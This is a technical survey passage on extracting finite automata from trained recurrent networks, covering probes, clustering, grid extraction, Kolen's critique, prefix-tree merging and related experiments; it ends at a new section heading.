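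These models also learn less in training than theory says they can represent. In the 2026 benchmark, Gated DeltaNet, a relative of DeltaNet, was trained on sequences of up to 256 updates to a set of variables and tested on up to 64,000. It was perfectly accurate when updates set a variable to a constant or added to it modulo some number. When updates could swap two variables, the version with negative eigenvalues stayed accurate only up to about ten times the training length, although in theory it can represent a solution for any length. In *M²RNN* (2026), Gated DeltaNet failed altogether to learn to track the order of three items as they were rearranged, while a GRU trained on sequences of 128 steps was at least 99.5% accurate up to 512. In *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026), Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito prove that a state-space model can reproduce any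 Moore machine, an automaton with an output attached to each state. In their construction, however, the input at each step already encodes the machine's current state, so the hard part of the computation happens outside the linear update. The state-space models they trained from random starting weights needed orders of magnitude more data than algorithms that learn automata directly, and did not recover the state structure.

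## Comparing hidden states with an automaton that is already known

It is easiest to check whether a trained network has formed an automaton's states when the right automaton is known in advance. The experimenter picks a regular language, works out its minimal automaton and trains a network on strings from inside and outside the language. Then both machines read the same strings side by side. At the start and after every symbol, the experimenter writes down a pair, the network's hidden state and the automaton's state at that point. For the even-number-of-1s language and the string 1011, the pairs are

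$$(s_{\text{start}}, \text{Even}),\ (s_1, \text{Odd}),\ (s_{10}, \text{Odd}),\ (s_{101}, \text{Even}),\ (s_{1011}, \text{Odd}).$$

A couple of thousand short strings give about ten thousand different hidden vectors, each labelled with a state of the automaton.

The labels can be used to fit a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the automaton's state from the hidden vector. A probe that succeeds is a candidate for the map $m$ in the definition of a state match. The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the vector's components for each automaton state and picks the state with the largest sum. The regions of hidden space assigned to different states therefore have flat boundaries.

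The other use is to hide the labels while an algorithm groups the vectors by distance alone, then use them to check whether each group belongs to a single state. This test is harder, and it matters because people who build an automaton by clustering hidden states usually have no labels.

### Groups of states

Michalenko and colleagues ran the first kind of comparison on about 500 randomly generated regular languages, whose minimal automata had up to 14 states. They trained one Elman-type network per language on 1,000 strings, half of them valid. They made the invalid strings by swapping or shuffling the symbols of valid ones. Their nonlinear probes, though more flexible, did no better than their linear ones, but none was very accurate, and accuracy fell as the automata grew.

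The networks may, then, have kept a coarser version of the automaton. To look for one, Michalenko and colleagues tried merging each pair of automaton states, chose the merger that raised the probe's accuracy most, and repeated this until only two groups were left. Merging always makes the probe's task easier, since with one group it can't be wrong, so they compared their mergers with random ones. Their mergers raised accuracy more than the random ones did, and a few were usually enough to reach 90%.

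Many of the mergers made sense. In a language of simple email addresses, the procedure combined two states that both read a run of letters from a to d, at different places in the address. In a language of dates, it tended to combine states that stood for the same position in the string.

A map onto groups is much weaker than a state match. One of the paper's languages consists of an optional block of three or more digits from 4 to 6, then a 3, then at least one more digit from 4 to 6. Its automaton has one state for a long run of these digits before the 3 and another for a run after it, and the two states appeared together in a plot of the network's hidden vectors. If we merge them, the current state no longer records whether the 3 has appeared. If the next symbol is a 3, it might be the expected one or an error, so the merged state has two possible successors. Such a machine accepts a string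 if any path through it ends in acceptance, so this one accepts 444 and 3434, neither of which is in the language. Merging keeps every valid string but can let in invalid ones. It also breaks the middle condition of a state match, because the group and the next symbol no longer determine the next group. The argument that extended agreement from single steps to strings of every length therefore no longer holds.

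The merger also cannot be literally true of a network that classifies every string correctly. If the network were in the same hidden state after 444 and after 34, it would give both the same answer, but only 34 is valid. Either the two sets of vectors differ in a way that the probe misses, or the network makes mistakes. The second explanation seems likely for many of these networks, which only had to reach a threshold accuracy. Even an oversized nonlinear probe never fitted its training data without error, as one would expect if vectors from different states were almost identical.

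Michalenko and colleagues also measured how often the middle condition held. They applied the probe before and after each step of the network, then checked whether the automaton would move from the first state to the second on the same symbol. It usually did after a few mergers, but a high rate of agreement per step does not mean that the network matches the automaton. If 1% of steps failed independently, only 37% of strings with 100 symbols would have no failures.

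### Clusters in 1,350 networks

The states separate much more cleanly in the experiments of Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*. They used 59 regular languages, of which 54 were defined by random automata with 5 to 12 states and five came from earlier work, including a model of a server for the messaging protocol MQTT. On each language they trained four kinds of network: Elman networks with tanh activation, Elman networks with ReLU activation, $\max(0,x)$, LSTMs and GRUs. Three sizes and two runs of each gave 1,416 networks, and they kept the 1,350 that classified at least 80% of test strings correctly. The training set had 50,000 strings of up to 15 symbols, and they aimed for three passes in a row without a validation error. For the LSTMs they joined $h$ and $c$ into one vector, as the definition of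 the hidden state requires.

To judge a cluster, they defined an ambiguity score based on entropy. If $p_q$ is the share of the vectors in cluster $k$ that carry the label $q$, and the automaton has $|Q|$ states, then

$$\text{amb}(k) = -\sum_{q} p_q \log_{|Q|} p_q .$$

The score is 0 when all the vectors in the cluster come from one state and 1 when they are spread evenly over all the states. Take a two-state automaton and a cluster with 90 vectors from one state and 10 from the other:

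$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.137 + 0.332 \approx 0.47 .$$

So one stray vector in ten already raises the score to almost half its maximum. With a 12-state automaton, the same cluster would score only 0.13 because the logarithm has a larger base, so scores are hard to compare between languages. The score of a clustering is the average of its clusters' scores, weighted by cluster size. For a probe, all the vectors it assigns to one state count as a cluster. Muškardin and colleagues call a result perfect if the weighted average is exactly 0.

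In the table, $n$ is the number of states in the minimal automaton. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis are linear probes that use the labels. K-means assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres, and mean shift finds peaks in the density of the vectors, both without using the labels.

| Method | Average number of groups | Networks with a perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 1,235 (91%) |
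| Linear discriminant analysis | 8 | 1,003 (74%) |
| K-means, $k = n$ | 8.5 | 49 (4%) |
| K-means, $k = 4n$ | 33 | 432 (32%) |
| K-means, $k = 8n$ | 67 | 783 (58%) |
| Mean shift, 1/4 of default width | 136 | 1,296 (96%) |
| Mean shift, 1/8 of default width | 391 | 1,331 (99%) |

The logistic regression figure is strong evidence that most of these networks hold the automaton's state in an easily readable form. The hidden vectors had at most a few hundred components, too few for a linear rule to fit arbitrary labels on ten thousand scattered points. But Muškardin and colleagues scored the probe on the same vectors they had fitted it to, so "separable" here means separable on that sample.

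K-means with $k=n$ almost always failed, because the vectors for each automaton state formed several compact clouds instead of one. Minsky's construction is similar, with a separate unit for each pair of a state and a symbol. None of the languages had more than six symbols, so $6n$ clusters would have been enough for a network of that design. Yet even with $8n$, k-means put vectors from different states in the same cluster in 42% of the networks. Most of those failures were slight, with an average ambiguity of 0.018 over all the networks, but the worst case reached 0.67. The distance between two vectors is only a rough guide to whether they represent the same state, since vectors that are far apart can lead to the same later answers, while a small difference can change a later answer.

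Mean shift's apparent advantage over even the probes that see the labels is much weaker than it looks, because splitting the vectors into many small clusters can lower the ambiguity. A cluster with one vector in it has an ambiguity of 0 whatever the network has learned. The number of clusters mean shift finds depends on the width of the window in which it looks for a peak. At the default width, it usually found a single cluster, and the ambiguity was close to 1. At an eighth of that width, it found 500 or more clusters for a quarter of the networks, and up to about 1,500 among roughly 2,500 vectors (the method is slow, so Muškardin and colleagues gave it only a quarter of the data). They themselves say that the number of clusters weakens their finding.

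Of the network types, GRUs gave the cleanest clusters, and both linear probes separated the states perfectly in 88% of the GRUs. Elman networks with ReLU gave the most ambiguous clusters, possibly because their hidden values, like those in an LSTM's cell, have no upper limit.

More accurate networks also tend to have cleaner clusters. When Muškardin and colleagues followed an LSTM through training, its ambiguity fell as its accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.96. In a separate experiment, they wrote automata directly into the weights of tanh networks, added noise and retrained. K-means with $6n$ clusters was perfect on 90 of the 95 networks that reached 100% accuracy. These networks were more accurate, but they also started close to a clean solution, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of accuracy.

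I expect that differences in training account for much of the gap between the two studies. Muškardin and colleagues used 50 times as many strings per language and tried to train until there were no more errors. The merged states that Michalenko and colleagues found may often be states the network had not finished learning to tell apart.

### How the match forms during training

In van Rossem and Saxe's even-or-odd experiment, a tree of hidden states merged into a finite automaton. The reason is not obvious, because a tree that stores the right answer at every node already has zero training error, and the training procedure did not penalise the network for having many states.

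Van Rossem and Saxe's explanation rests on continuity. Suppose two prefixes require the same outputs for every continuation, and the network already produces the right outputs for one of them. Because the network's outputs vary smoothly with the hidden vector, moving the second prefix's vector towards the first's also moves its output towards the right answer. This is often the fastest way to reduce the error, so gradient descent pulls the two vectors together.

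To make this precise, they model two nearby hidden vectors that can move freely, with $N$ possible continuations and a separate smooth output map for each. If $d_0$ is the initial distance between the vectors, the distance $d$ at the end of training satisfies

$$d^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}A + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}A^2 + B^2}, \qquad A = d_0^2 - \kappa N\,\frac{e_0^2}{d_0^2}, \qquad B^2 = \kappa N\, e_*^2 .$$

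Here $e_*^2$ is the average squared difference between the correct outputs for the two prefixes over the $N$ continuations, $e_0^2$ is the same average for the network's initial outputs, and $\kappa$ is the learning rate of the hidden vectors divided by that of the output maps.

The vectors merge completely only if $B = 0$ and $A$ is negative. The first condition holds only if the two prefixes have the same correct answer for every continuation in the training data. This is the definition of equivalent prefixes, restricted to those continuations. The second condition is more likely to hold for pairs that start close together and have many continuations. With small initial weights, each step of the network shrinks the differences between prefixes, so long prefixes start closer together than short ones. This would explain why pairs with a short prefix often stayed apart.

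The model also predicts that merging needs enough training data and small enough initial weights. Van Rossem and Saxe varied both, and every run fitted its training set. But accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped across a sharp boundary from 50%, which is chance level, to 100%. The network kept the full tree in the runs at chance level and formed a finite automaton in the runs that reached 100%.

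The network generalises when the last open branch closes, so that every transition leads to an existing state. For example, when a network trained on strings of up to ten symbols reads a string of 10,000, its state after eleven symbols is one that some prefix of at most ten symbols also reaches. Replacing the first eleven symbols with that shorter prefix changes neither the network's answer nor the correct one, because only equivalent prefixes have merged. Repeating this eventually leaves a string of at most ten symbols, which is a training string that the network answers correctly. The same argument applies to every length, which is why the network's answers became correct at all tested lengths at once.

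In practice the merged vectors differ slightly (the cutoff was 1% of the typical spread), so the replacement argument holds only if these differences do not grow. The tests up to length 10,000 suggest that they did not grow in this network. Similar dynamics appeared with tanh in place of ReLU and on random automata with up to seven states. The model assumes little beyond smoothness and flexibility, so it may well apply to LSTMs, but these experiments did not include any.

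### What a probe cannot show

A linear probe can be perfect on short prefixes even when the network has no finite automaton and does no better than guessing on longer strings. On the even-or-odd task, the automaton's state is the same as the correct answer, so the network's linear output layer is a linear probe for the state. This layer was right on every training string, including in the runs that kept the full tree.

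A probe draws regions in the hidden space and shows that the sampled vectors lie in the right ones. A state match also requires that from *every* reachable vector in a region, each symbol leads into the correct next region. The one-unit LSTM for the even-number-of-1s language, whose gates never fully close, can pass the first test and fail the second. The rule "$h$ below 0.4 means Even" is a perfect probe on any string one would think to test. But while the LSTM reads 0s in the Even state, its input gate is slightly open, at about 0.000045, and each 0 adds that much to the cell. The gate closes further as $h$ rises, which slows the drift, but in exact arithmetic $h$ still reaches 0.3 after roughly 100 million 0s. The probe's output is still correctly Even. The next 1 should then take $h$ to about 0.76, but it only takes it to just under 0.4, and the network gives the wrong answer. (In 32-bit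 arithmetic the drift stalls near 0.22, where the additions are too small to change the stored number, and the next 1 works as it should.) Ruling out such failures requires a proof about whole regions, which can't be replaced by testing more sampled points.

Trained networks can fail in a similar way after far fewer symbols. In *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2025) trained simple recurrent networks on 27 tasks from hardware and software verification, whose automata have 3 to 105 states. The languages contain infinite strings, which Pert and colleagues encoded as a finite beginning, a marker and a part that repeats forever. All 27 networks scored 100% on strings of up to 64 symbols, the longest in training, and 25 stayed at or near 100% up to 512. The other two were perfect well past 64 symbols, but began to decline at about 300 and 345 and fell to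 chance. Both tasks have an accepting state that the automaton can never leave, so the network has to remember one fact for the rest of the string, and Pert and colleagues suspect that this is the cause. A probe fitted on strings of training length would have covered only lengths at which these networks made no mistakes.

What separates the stable networks from the others is whether they correct small errors in the hidden state. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that one large class of networks cannot do so. These are the networks with a linear (strictly speaking, affine) update between states, such as Mamba and DeltaNet. Take a sequence of symbols that returns every automaton state to itself, such as 11 on the even-or-odd task. Reading it changes the hidden vector $h$ into $Ah + b$. If the vectors $c_1$ and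 $c_2$ for two automaton states both come back exactly, subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$A(c_1 - c_2) = c_1 - c_2 .$$

An error in the direction from $c_1$ to $c_2$ therefore also comes back at full size, and errors in this direction are the ones that can turn one state into the other. Each pass adds new errors to the old ones.

Chung and colleagues measured the build-up with a ratio. They divided the average distance of the hidden vectors from the centre of their own state by the smallest distance between two such centres, both as seen through the network's output weights. When this ratio is below one half, a typical vector is still nearest to its own centre. They tested affine models on tracking the order of three items, with training on up to 60 symbols. The length at which a model's ratio first passed one half predicted well the length at which it failed (correlation 0.87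 on logarithmic scales). The median ratio at failure was 0.97, so the scatter within a state was about as large as the gap between states. A probe fitted early in the string would have worked well and would not have revealed the later failure.

Chung and colleagues also added noise to the hidden state at step 20 and compared it with the hidden state from an undisturbed run on the same symbols. In a tanh network, and in one whose gate depends on its own state, the difference shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. Both networks tracked the automaton's state up to the longest length tested, 1,000. They did not test a standard LSTM. An LSTM's gates depend on its state, so their theorem allows it to correct errors but doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, a cell component with its forget gate at 1 and its input gate at 0 keeps an old error along with the value it stores.

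A failed probe can also mislead. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* that the smallest networks they trained to repeat a sequence stored it in a code based on vector magnitude, while larger networks used linear codes. A linear probe could miss the sequence stored in such a small network. Wrong answers on long strings don't prove that the automaton is missing either. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) studies linear recurrent networks that fit strings of the training length but fail on longer ones. Removing one input pathway, without retraining, restored exact answers on longer strings in 18 of 20 runs. Those networks had learned the right transitions, but the extra pathway was corrupting the result.

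## Building an automaton by grouping hidden states

When nobody knows the right automaton in advance, the hidden vectors have no labels, and the states have to come from the vectors themselves. The oldest approach treats vectors that lie close together as one state. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a version that later researchers adapted. The general procedure has five steps:

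1. Run the trained network on many strings and record the hidden vector after every prefix.
2. Divide the space of hidden vectors into regions, with a fixed grid or a clustering algorithm. Each region that the network visits becomes a state, and the region of the initial vector is the start state.
3. For each region and symbol, find the region that the network moves to, and draw that transition.
4. Settle conflicts. These arise when vectors in one region move to different regions on the same symbol, or when the network accepts at some of them and rejects at others.
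5. Minimise the result with a standard algorithm such as Hopcroft's.

Omlin and Giles group hidden states with a grid. Each of their $N$ state units takes values between 0 and 1, and they cut this range into $q$ equal intervals, which gives $q^N$ cells. They carry out the first and third steps together. Starting from the initial vector, they try every symbol, then every symbol after each of those, and so on. When the network enters a cell for the first time, the cell becomes a new state and the search continues from the vector reached. When it enters a cell it has visited before, they draw the transition and stop following that branch.

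The one-unit LSTM that recognizes strings with an even number of 1s is a convenient test case. Its output gate is always open, so $h$ determines the LSTM's cell value and a grid on $h$ alone is enough. With $q=2$, the grid has a lower cell and an upper cell, divided at 0.5. The start vector is in the lower cell. A 0 leaves the network there, and a 1 takes $h$ to about 0.76, in the upper cell. From there, a 0 changes almost nothing, and a 1 brings $h$ back to about 0.005. These four steps of the network give the correct two-state automaton.

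That automaton is more accurate than the LSTM, which in exact arithmetic drifts into an error after a very long run of 0s. The search never gets to the drifted vectors, because Omlin and Giles settle conflicts by following only the vector that reached a cell first. This can be an advantage, since people can still extract a correct automaton from a network that does badly on long strings, as Tiňo, Horne and colleagues note in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*. But such an automaton doesn't help find the strings on which the network fails.

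There are other ways to settle conflicts. Merrill and Tsilivis describe a k-means procedure in which the vectors in a cluster vote on its label and on each transition. If 40% of them go to a different cluster from the majority on some symbol, the finished automaton omits those transitions. Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre (2019), in *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences*, keep every transition they observe, so a state can have several successors on one symbol, and then convert the result into a deterministic automaton. As with the merged states of Michalenko and colleagues, this automaton may accept invalid strings. Neither method restores the middle condition for a state match.

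### The Tomita languages

Researchers test most of these methods on seven small regular languages that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. The sizes below come from Blair and Pollack's *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (1995).

| | Strings in the language | States in the minimal automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only a's | 2 |
| 2 | "ab" repeated | 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of a's directly followed by an odd run of b's | 5 |
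| 4 | no "aaa" anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of a's and an even number of b's | 4 |
| 6 | the numbers of a's and b's differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | some b's, then a's, then b's, then a's (any of these runs may be empty) | 5 |

These counts include the dead state, which represents prefixes that have already broken the pattern. Languages 5 and 6 have no dead state because every prefix can still be extended to a string in the language. Some papers leave out the dead state, so their counts for the other five languages are one lower.

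The Tomita languages are an easy test because their automata have at most five states and use only two symbols. A method that fails on them has a serious problem, but success is little evidence that it will work on larger automata.

### How many regions

The coarsest useful grid has two intervals per dimension. With 50 units, it has $2^{50}$ cells, about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$. An LSTM with 50 units has 100 state values, so its grid has $2^{100}$ cells, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Omlin and Giles extracted automata from networks with eight state units, for which a two-interval grid has 256 cells.

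The search only has to visit the cells that the network enters, and Omlin and Giles argue that the vectors for one state often fall into a few neighbouring cells. This helps less as the dimension grows. If the vectors for one state lie on both sides of the midpoint in 20 dimensions, the grid can split them into as many as $2^{20}$ groups, about a million. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) concludes that the method does not scale to networks with hundreds or thousands of hidden values.

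Omlin and Giles look for the smallest $q$ whose automaton classifies all the training strings correctly. However, they found that several different automata from the same network could pass this test. These automata may classify other strings differently, so the test isn't enough to identify which of them is closest to the network.

Clustering avoids the grid, but someone has to choose the number of clusters, $k$. If $k$ is too small, a region contains vectors that need different treatment. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, look for two signs of this: the network accepts at one vector in a region and rejects at another, or two prefixes share a region but some continuation separates them. In either case they split the region with a flat boundary. For two conflicting vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$, the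 boundary passes through the midpoint at right angles to the line between them:

$$(h_2 - h_1)\cdot\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2)\right) = 0.$$

Their regions serve as a check inside a query-based method, but they also show that the usual guides to $k$ can be unreliable. The "elbow" rule picks the number of clusters beyond which adding more no longer tightens the groups much. For an LSTM with 16 units trained on Tomita 7, the rule gave two clusters, but after the splits there were nine regions for an automaton with five states.

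The silhouette score, another guide to choosing $k$, can lead to the opposite choice. It compares each vector's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, and ranges from −1 to 1. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues trained an LSTM with eight cells to predict the next symbol in strings from the Reber grammar, a finite-state grammar with fewer than ten states that psychologists have used since 1967. They recorded only the cells' outputs, so they may have missed information that the network kept in $c$. They tried values of $k$ between 6 and 500, and the score began to fall only when $k$ reached about 400.

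The extracted automata accepted between 70% and 100% of valid strings for $k$ above 50, and between 85% and 100% for $k$ above 100. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues conclude that a larger $k$ increases precision but reduces generality. These percentages cover only valid strings, so an automaton that accepted every string would score 100%.

Too many clusters are usually safer than too few, because minimisation can remove surplus states if their transitions are right. Muškardin and colleagues also found that one automaton state often corresponds to several separate groups of vectors, which supports using more clusters. But with 5,000 recorded vectors and 500 clusters, each cluster has only ten vectors on average, so some transitions may never appear in the sample. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici use an algorithm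 called CrySSMEx that doesn't need a fixed $k$. It divides the space by how the network behaves and merges equivalent states as it goes.

### Kolen's objection and Casey's reply

Grouping hidden states this way assumes that vectors close together will keep behaving alike. In the 1993 conference paper *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argued that this assumption can produce finite-state descriptions of networks that have no finite set of states. Nearby vectors may still give different outputs after further input.

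Kolen's example is a network with three state units that outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The points first lay on both sides of the output boundary at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole set of states that the network visits. A finer grid only delays the effect of this spreading. If distances double at every step, making the cells ten times narrower delays it by about three steps. The vectors from any one cell eventually end up in several cells, so the extracted machine looks nondeterministic even though the network is deterministic.

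Kolen's second argument is about the observer. An observer watches a white dot on a spinning wheel and, at regular intervals, writes l if the dot is on the left or r if it is on the right. Each turn gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. Together, the sequences from wheels of many different speeds form a language that a machine with a stack can accept but no finite automaton can. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same wheels give a language that even a machine with a stack cannot accept, so the complexity comes from how the observer divides the circle.

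The second argument seems weaker than the first when the network is a recogniser. Training fixes which vectors count as "accept", so the observer can choose only the internal regions, not the network's language. The first argument is a real objection, but Kolen's small network receives no varying input and was not trained on a language. His example shows that nearby states can separate in this way, but not how often they do so in trained networks.

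Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a network which performs a finite-state computation must organise its state space like the minimal automaton. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (the initials stand for discrete-time recurrent neural network) explains what this means when the computation is robust. Each automaton state $q$ has its own closed region $X_q$. The regions do not overlap, and each has a non-empty interior, so it contains at least a small ball. The same text defines finite-state behaviour by a condition on transitions. If $f_a$ is the network's update on the symbol $a$, then

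$$f_a(X_q) \subseteq X_{\delta(q,a)} \quad \text{for every state } q \text{ and symbol } a.$$

This condition extends the middle condition for a state match from the reachable vectors to whole regions. It allows nearby vectors to move apart, as in Kolen's example, as long as they stay inside the right region.

The theorem also gives grid extraction some support. As Tiňo and colleagues explain, a finite number of cells is always enough to cover Casey's regions without ambiguity. This follows if the state space is bounded, because closed regions that do not overlap then have some smallest distance $\varepsilon$ between them, and a cell whose diagonal is shorter than $\varepsilon$ can't touch two of them. With $N$ units between 0 and 1, each divided into $q$ intervals, the diagonal is $\sqrt{N}/q$, so any $q$ above $\sqrt{N}/\varepsilon$ is enough. For 50 units and a gap of 0.5, this means 15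 intervals per unit, or about $6 \times 10^{58}$ cells. A fine enough grid is therefore guaranteed to exist, but it may be far too large to search. The argument may also not apply to an LSTM, because its cell values may be unbounded.

Casey's result has a more basic condition, which is that the network must perform a finite-state computation and keep doing so under noise, such as a digital computer's rounding errors. Casey also concluded, as Maass and Orponen did, that noisy networks can perform only finite-state computations. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) repaired a technical error in the original proof of that corollary. These results don't show that a particular trained network meets the condition, and Kolen's objection concerns networks that don't.

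Blair and Pollack found a practical way to look for such networks. They trained networks with two state units on Tomita's own small sets of example strings, extracted machines with a 200 × 200 grid and a 500 × 500 grid, and compared the sizes. If the network implements a finite automaton, the size should settle down as the grid gets finer. If not, it should keep growing. These were the sizes when each network had learned its training strings:

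| Tomita language | 200 × 200 grid | 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 |
| 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 |
| 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 |

Only the networks for languages 1 and 5 appear to be finite-state. The other five fitted the training strings with rules that no finite automaton can express, so Kolen's worry was justified for them. Blair and Pollack suggest that sparse training data made such rules easier to find than the expected regular language. Language 5 shows that a grid can be too coarse, since its machine shrank from 21 states to 7 when they refined the grid. The network's hidden vectors had no visible clusters, so a method that relied on seeing clusters would probably have missed the automaton.

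With further training, the networks for languages 4 and 6 became finite-state. The network for language 4 did so in a single pass through the data, during which the weights moved a distance of only 0.004 and the machine from the finer grid went from as many as 2,564 states to 4. The networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 were still not finite-state after 10,000 passes. Blair and Pollack treat the comparison as strong evidence but not proof. The comparison is practical only for networks with very few units.

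One response is to make the network form clusters during training. Das and Mozer's *Finite State Machine Induction* describes DOLCE, a network that treats each hidden vector as a discrete state corrupted by noise and learns to recover the original state. This makes it easier to extract an automaton, but it doesn't help explain an ordinary LSTM that is already trained.

### Merging the states of a prefix tree

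Merrill and Tsilivis begin with an automaton whose transitions are all correct and reduce it, rather than dividing the space first and then looking for transitions. They sample a few hundred short strings and build a tree with one node for each prefix. Each node stores the network's answer for that prefix and the hidden vector after it. The tree reproduces the network's answers on the sample but can't accept any string outside it.

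They then merge two nodes when both of these conditions hold:

- the network accepts both prefixes or rejects both;
- the cosine similarity of the two hidden vectors is above $1-\kappa$, for a small tolerance $\kappa$.

When two nodes merge, the resulting node keeps the transitions of both. Merging a node with one of its ancestors creates a loop, which lets the automaton handle strings of any length. Hopcroft's algorithm then minimizes the automaton.

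This method requires choosing a tolerance $\kappa$ instead of $k$. On Tomita 2, a tolerance of 0.5 merged too many states and left a machine that accepted only the empty string. A tolerance of 0.4 gave an almost minimal automaton. With 0.01, the machine was correct but had many redundant states, which minimisation removed. As with clusters, merging too little is safer than merging too much.

A value of 0.01 should work for their networks. A fully saturated tanh network has only −1s and 1s in its hidden vector. If two such vectors have 100 components and differ in just one, their cosine similarity is 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 never merges two different states. Real networks are only approximately saturated, but Merrill and Tsilivis prove a version of the result that allows for a small deviation.

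They tested the method on Elman networks with 100 units, using 300 strings per language for the tree. It recovered the correct automaton on every run for Tomita 1 to 6 and on three of five runs for Tomita 7, where its average accuracy was 99.6%. K-means with 20 clusters and majority votes also succeeded on the first six languages but reached only 57% accuracy on the seventh, even though it had four times as many clusters as the automaton has states.

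Cosine similarity could lead the method to merge LSTM states wrongly because it ignores the length of a vector. For example, an LSTM might recognise $a^n b^n$ with a counter in one component of its cell and another component that stays at 1. After aaa the cell is (3, 1), and after aaaa it is (4, 1). The network rejects both prefixes, and the two cell vectors have a similarity of 0.997, so the method would merge them and lose the count if it compared only the cells. Merrill and Tsilivis recommend their method mainly for simple recurrent networks and GRUs, and suggest that a future version could extract counter machines from LSTMs.

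Merrill and Tsilivis's most interesting finding is that training a network beyond perfect accuracy makes extraction easier. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on the development strings within one or two passes through the data. For Tomita 6, the network was perfectly accurate after both 2 and 20 passes, but extracting the correct automaton took far fewer strings after 20. For the first six languages, the number of states left after merging, before minimisation, also tended to fall as training continued, though it sometimes jumped suddenly.

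This resembles the merging that van Rossem and Saxe observed, except that here it continued after the answers were already right. Merrill and Tsilivis tentatively attribute it to the continued growth of the weights, which pushes the network closer to saturation. Training for longer is simple to try, but three of Blair and Pollack's networks stayed irregular for 10,000 passes, which suggests that it does not always work.

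### From states to programs

A list of states is a poor description of some computations, and a program can be much shorter. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, published in the journal *Entropy*, turn small recurrent networks into Python code automatically. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing what it computes. Next it looks for one of two patterns in the hidden vectors:

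- If the vectors form $2^b$ tight clusters, MIPS interprets them as $b$ bits and tries the possible assignments of bits to clusters, keeping the one that gives the shortest program.
- If they lie on a regular lattice, MIPS interprets them as integers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all separated by multiples of 1.5, so they stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5, with each integer multiplied by 1.5 and shifted by 0.2.

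The network's update is now a table of bits or integers, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces it. For a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden vectors formed four clusters, which stood for an output bit and a carry bit. The resulting program was the base-2 version of the ripple-carry method people learn at school. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly, but the proof does not cover the network.

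MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, and missed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so all 30 of MIPS's failures happened after training had succeeded.

MIPS did not always do better on tasks with smaller automata. It solved the running sum of a list of integers, which takes only one line of code but needs infinitely many states if the list can be any length. It also solved the running sum modulo 3, but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8, where the minimal automaton has only four to eight states. Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for failures. Sometimes noise or nonlinearity put a few wrong integers in the table, and no simple formula fitted it. In other tasks, such as finding the most common value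 so far, the network used continuous quantities that formed neither clusters nor a lattice. All the networks were simple recurrent networks with at most 81 hidden values, so the same patterns may not appear in a large LSTM.

### Very large and infinite alphabets

The methods so far draw one transition for each state and symbol. This becomes unwieldy when there are tens of thousands of symbols, and impossible when the inputs are real numbers, such as sensor readings. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore label transitions with intervals. (For inputs with several components, they use boxes, with one interval per component.)

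In Slimi and colleagues' method, the user first divides the possible inputs into finitely many classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. The method then builds a prefix tree as Merrill and Tsilivis do, except that inputs of the same class share a branch. If one sequence begins with 1.4 and another with 3.39, both follow a single transition labelled [1.4, 3.39]. Each node stores a box that contains the hidden vectors of all its prefixes. Nodes are merged when the network's outputs for them agree and the centres of their boxes point in nearly the same direction. If two sequences pass through the same classes but the network's outputs differ, the classes are too coarse and the user has to refine them.

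To test this, Slimi and colleagues rewrote the Tomita languages for real numbers. Language 4, for example, forbids three negative numbers in a row. The extracted automata agreed with simple Elman networks on every test sequence and had between one and four states, the same sizes as for the original languages. In the workshop version, they had reported much weaker results, with agreement of 63% to 99% on the real-valued languages and an 82-state automaton for the original Tomita 7. They later found errors in their code for merging and minimising, and in how they had trained the networks.

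The corrected results are good, but the test is easier than it sounds because the languages depend only on whether each number is negative. In Slimi and colleagues' worked example, the input classes also divide at zero, so sorting the inputs into these classes reduces the problem to two symbols again. With real sensor data, nobody would know in advance where the network's input classes divide, and finding those boundaries could be the hardest part.

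## Building an automaton by querying the network

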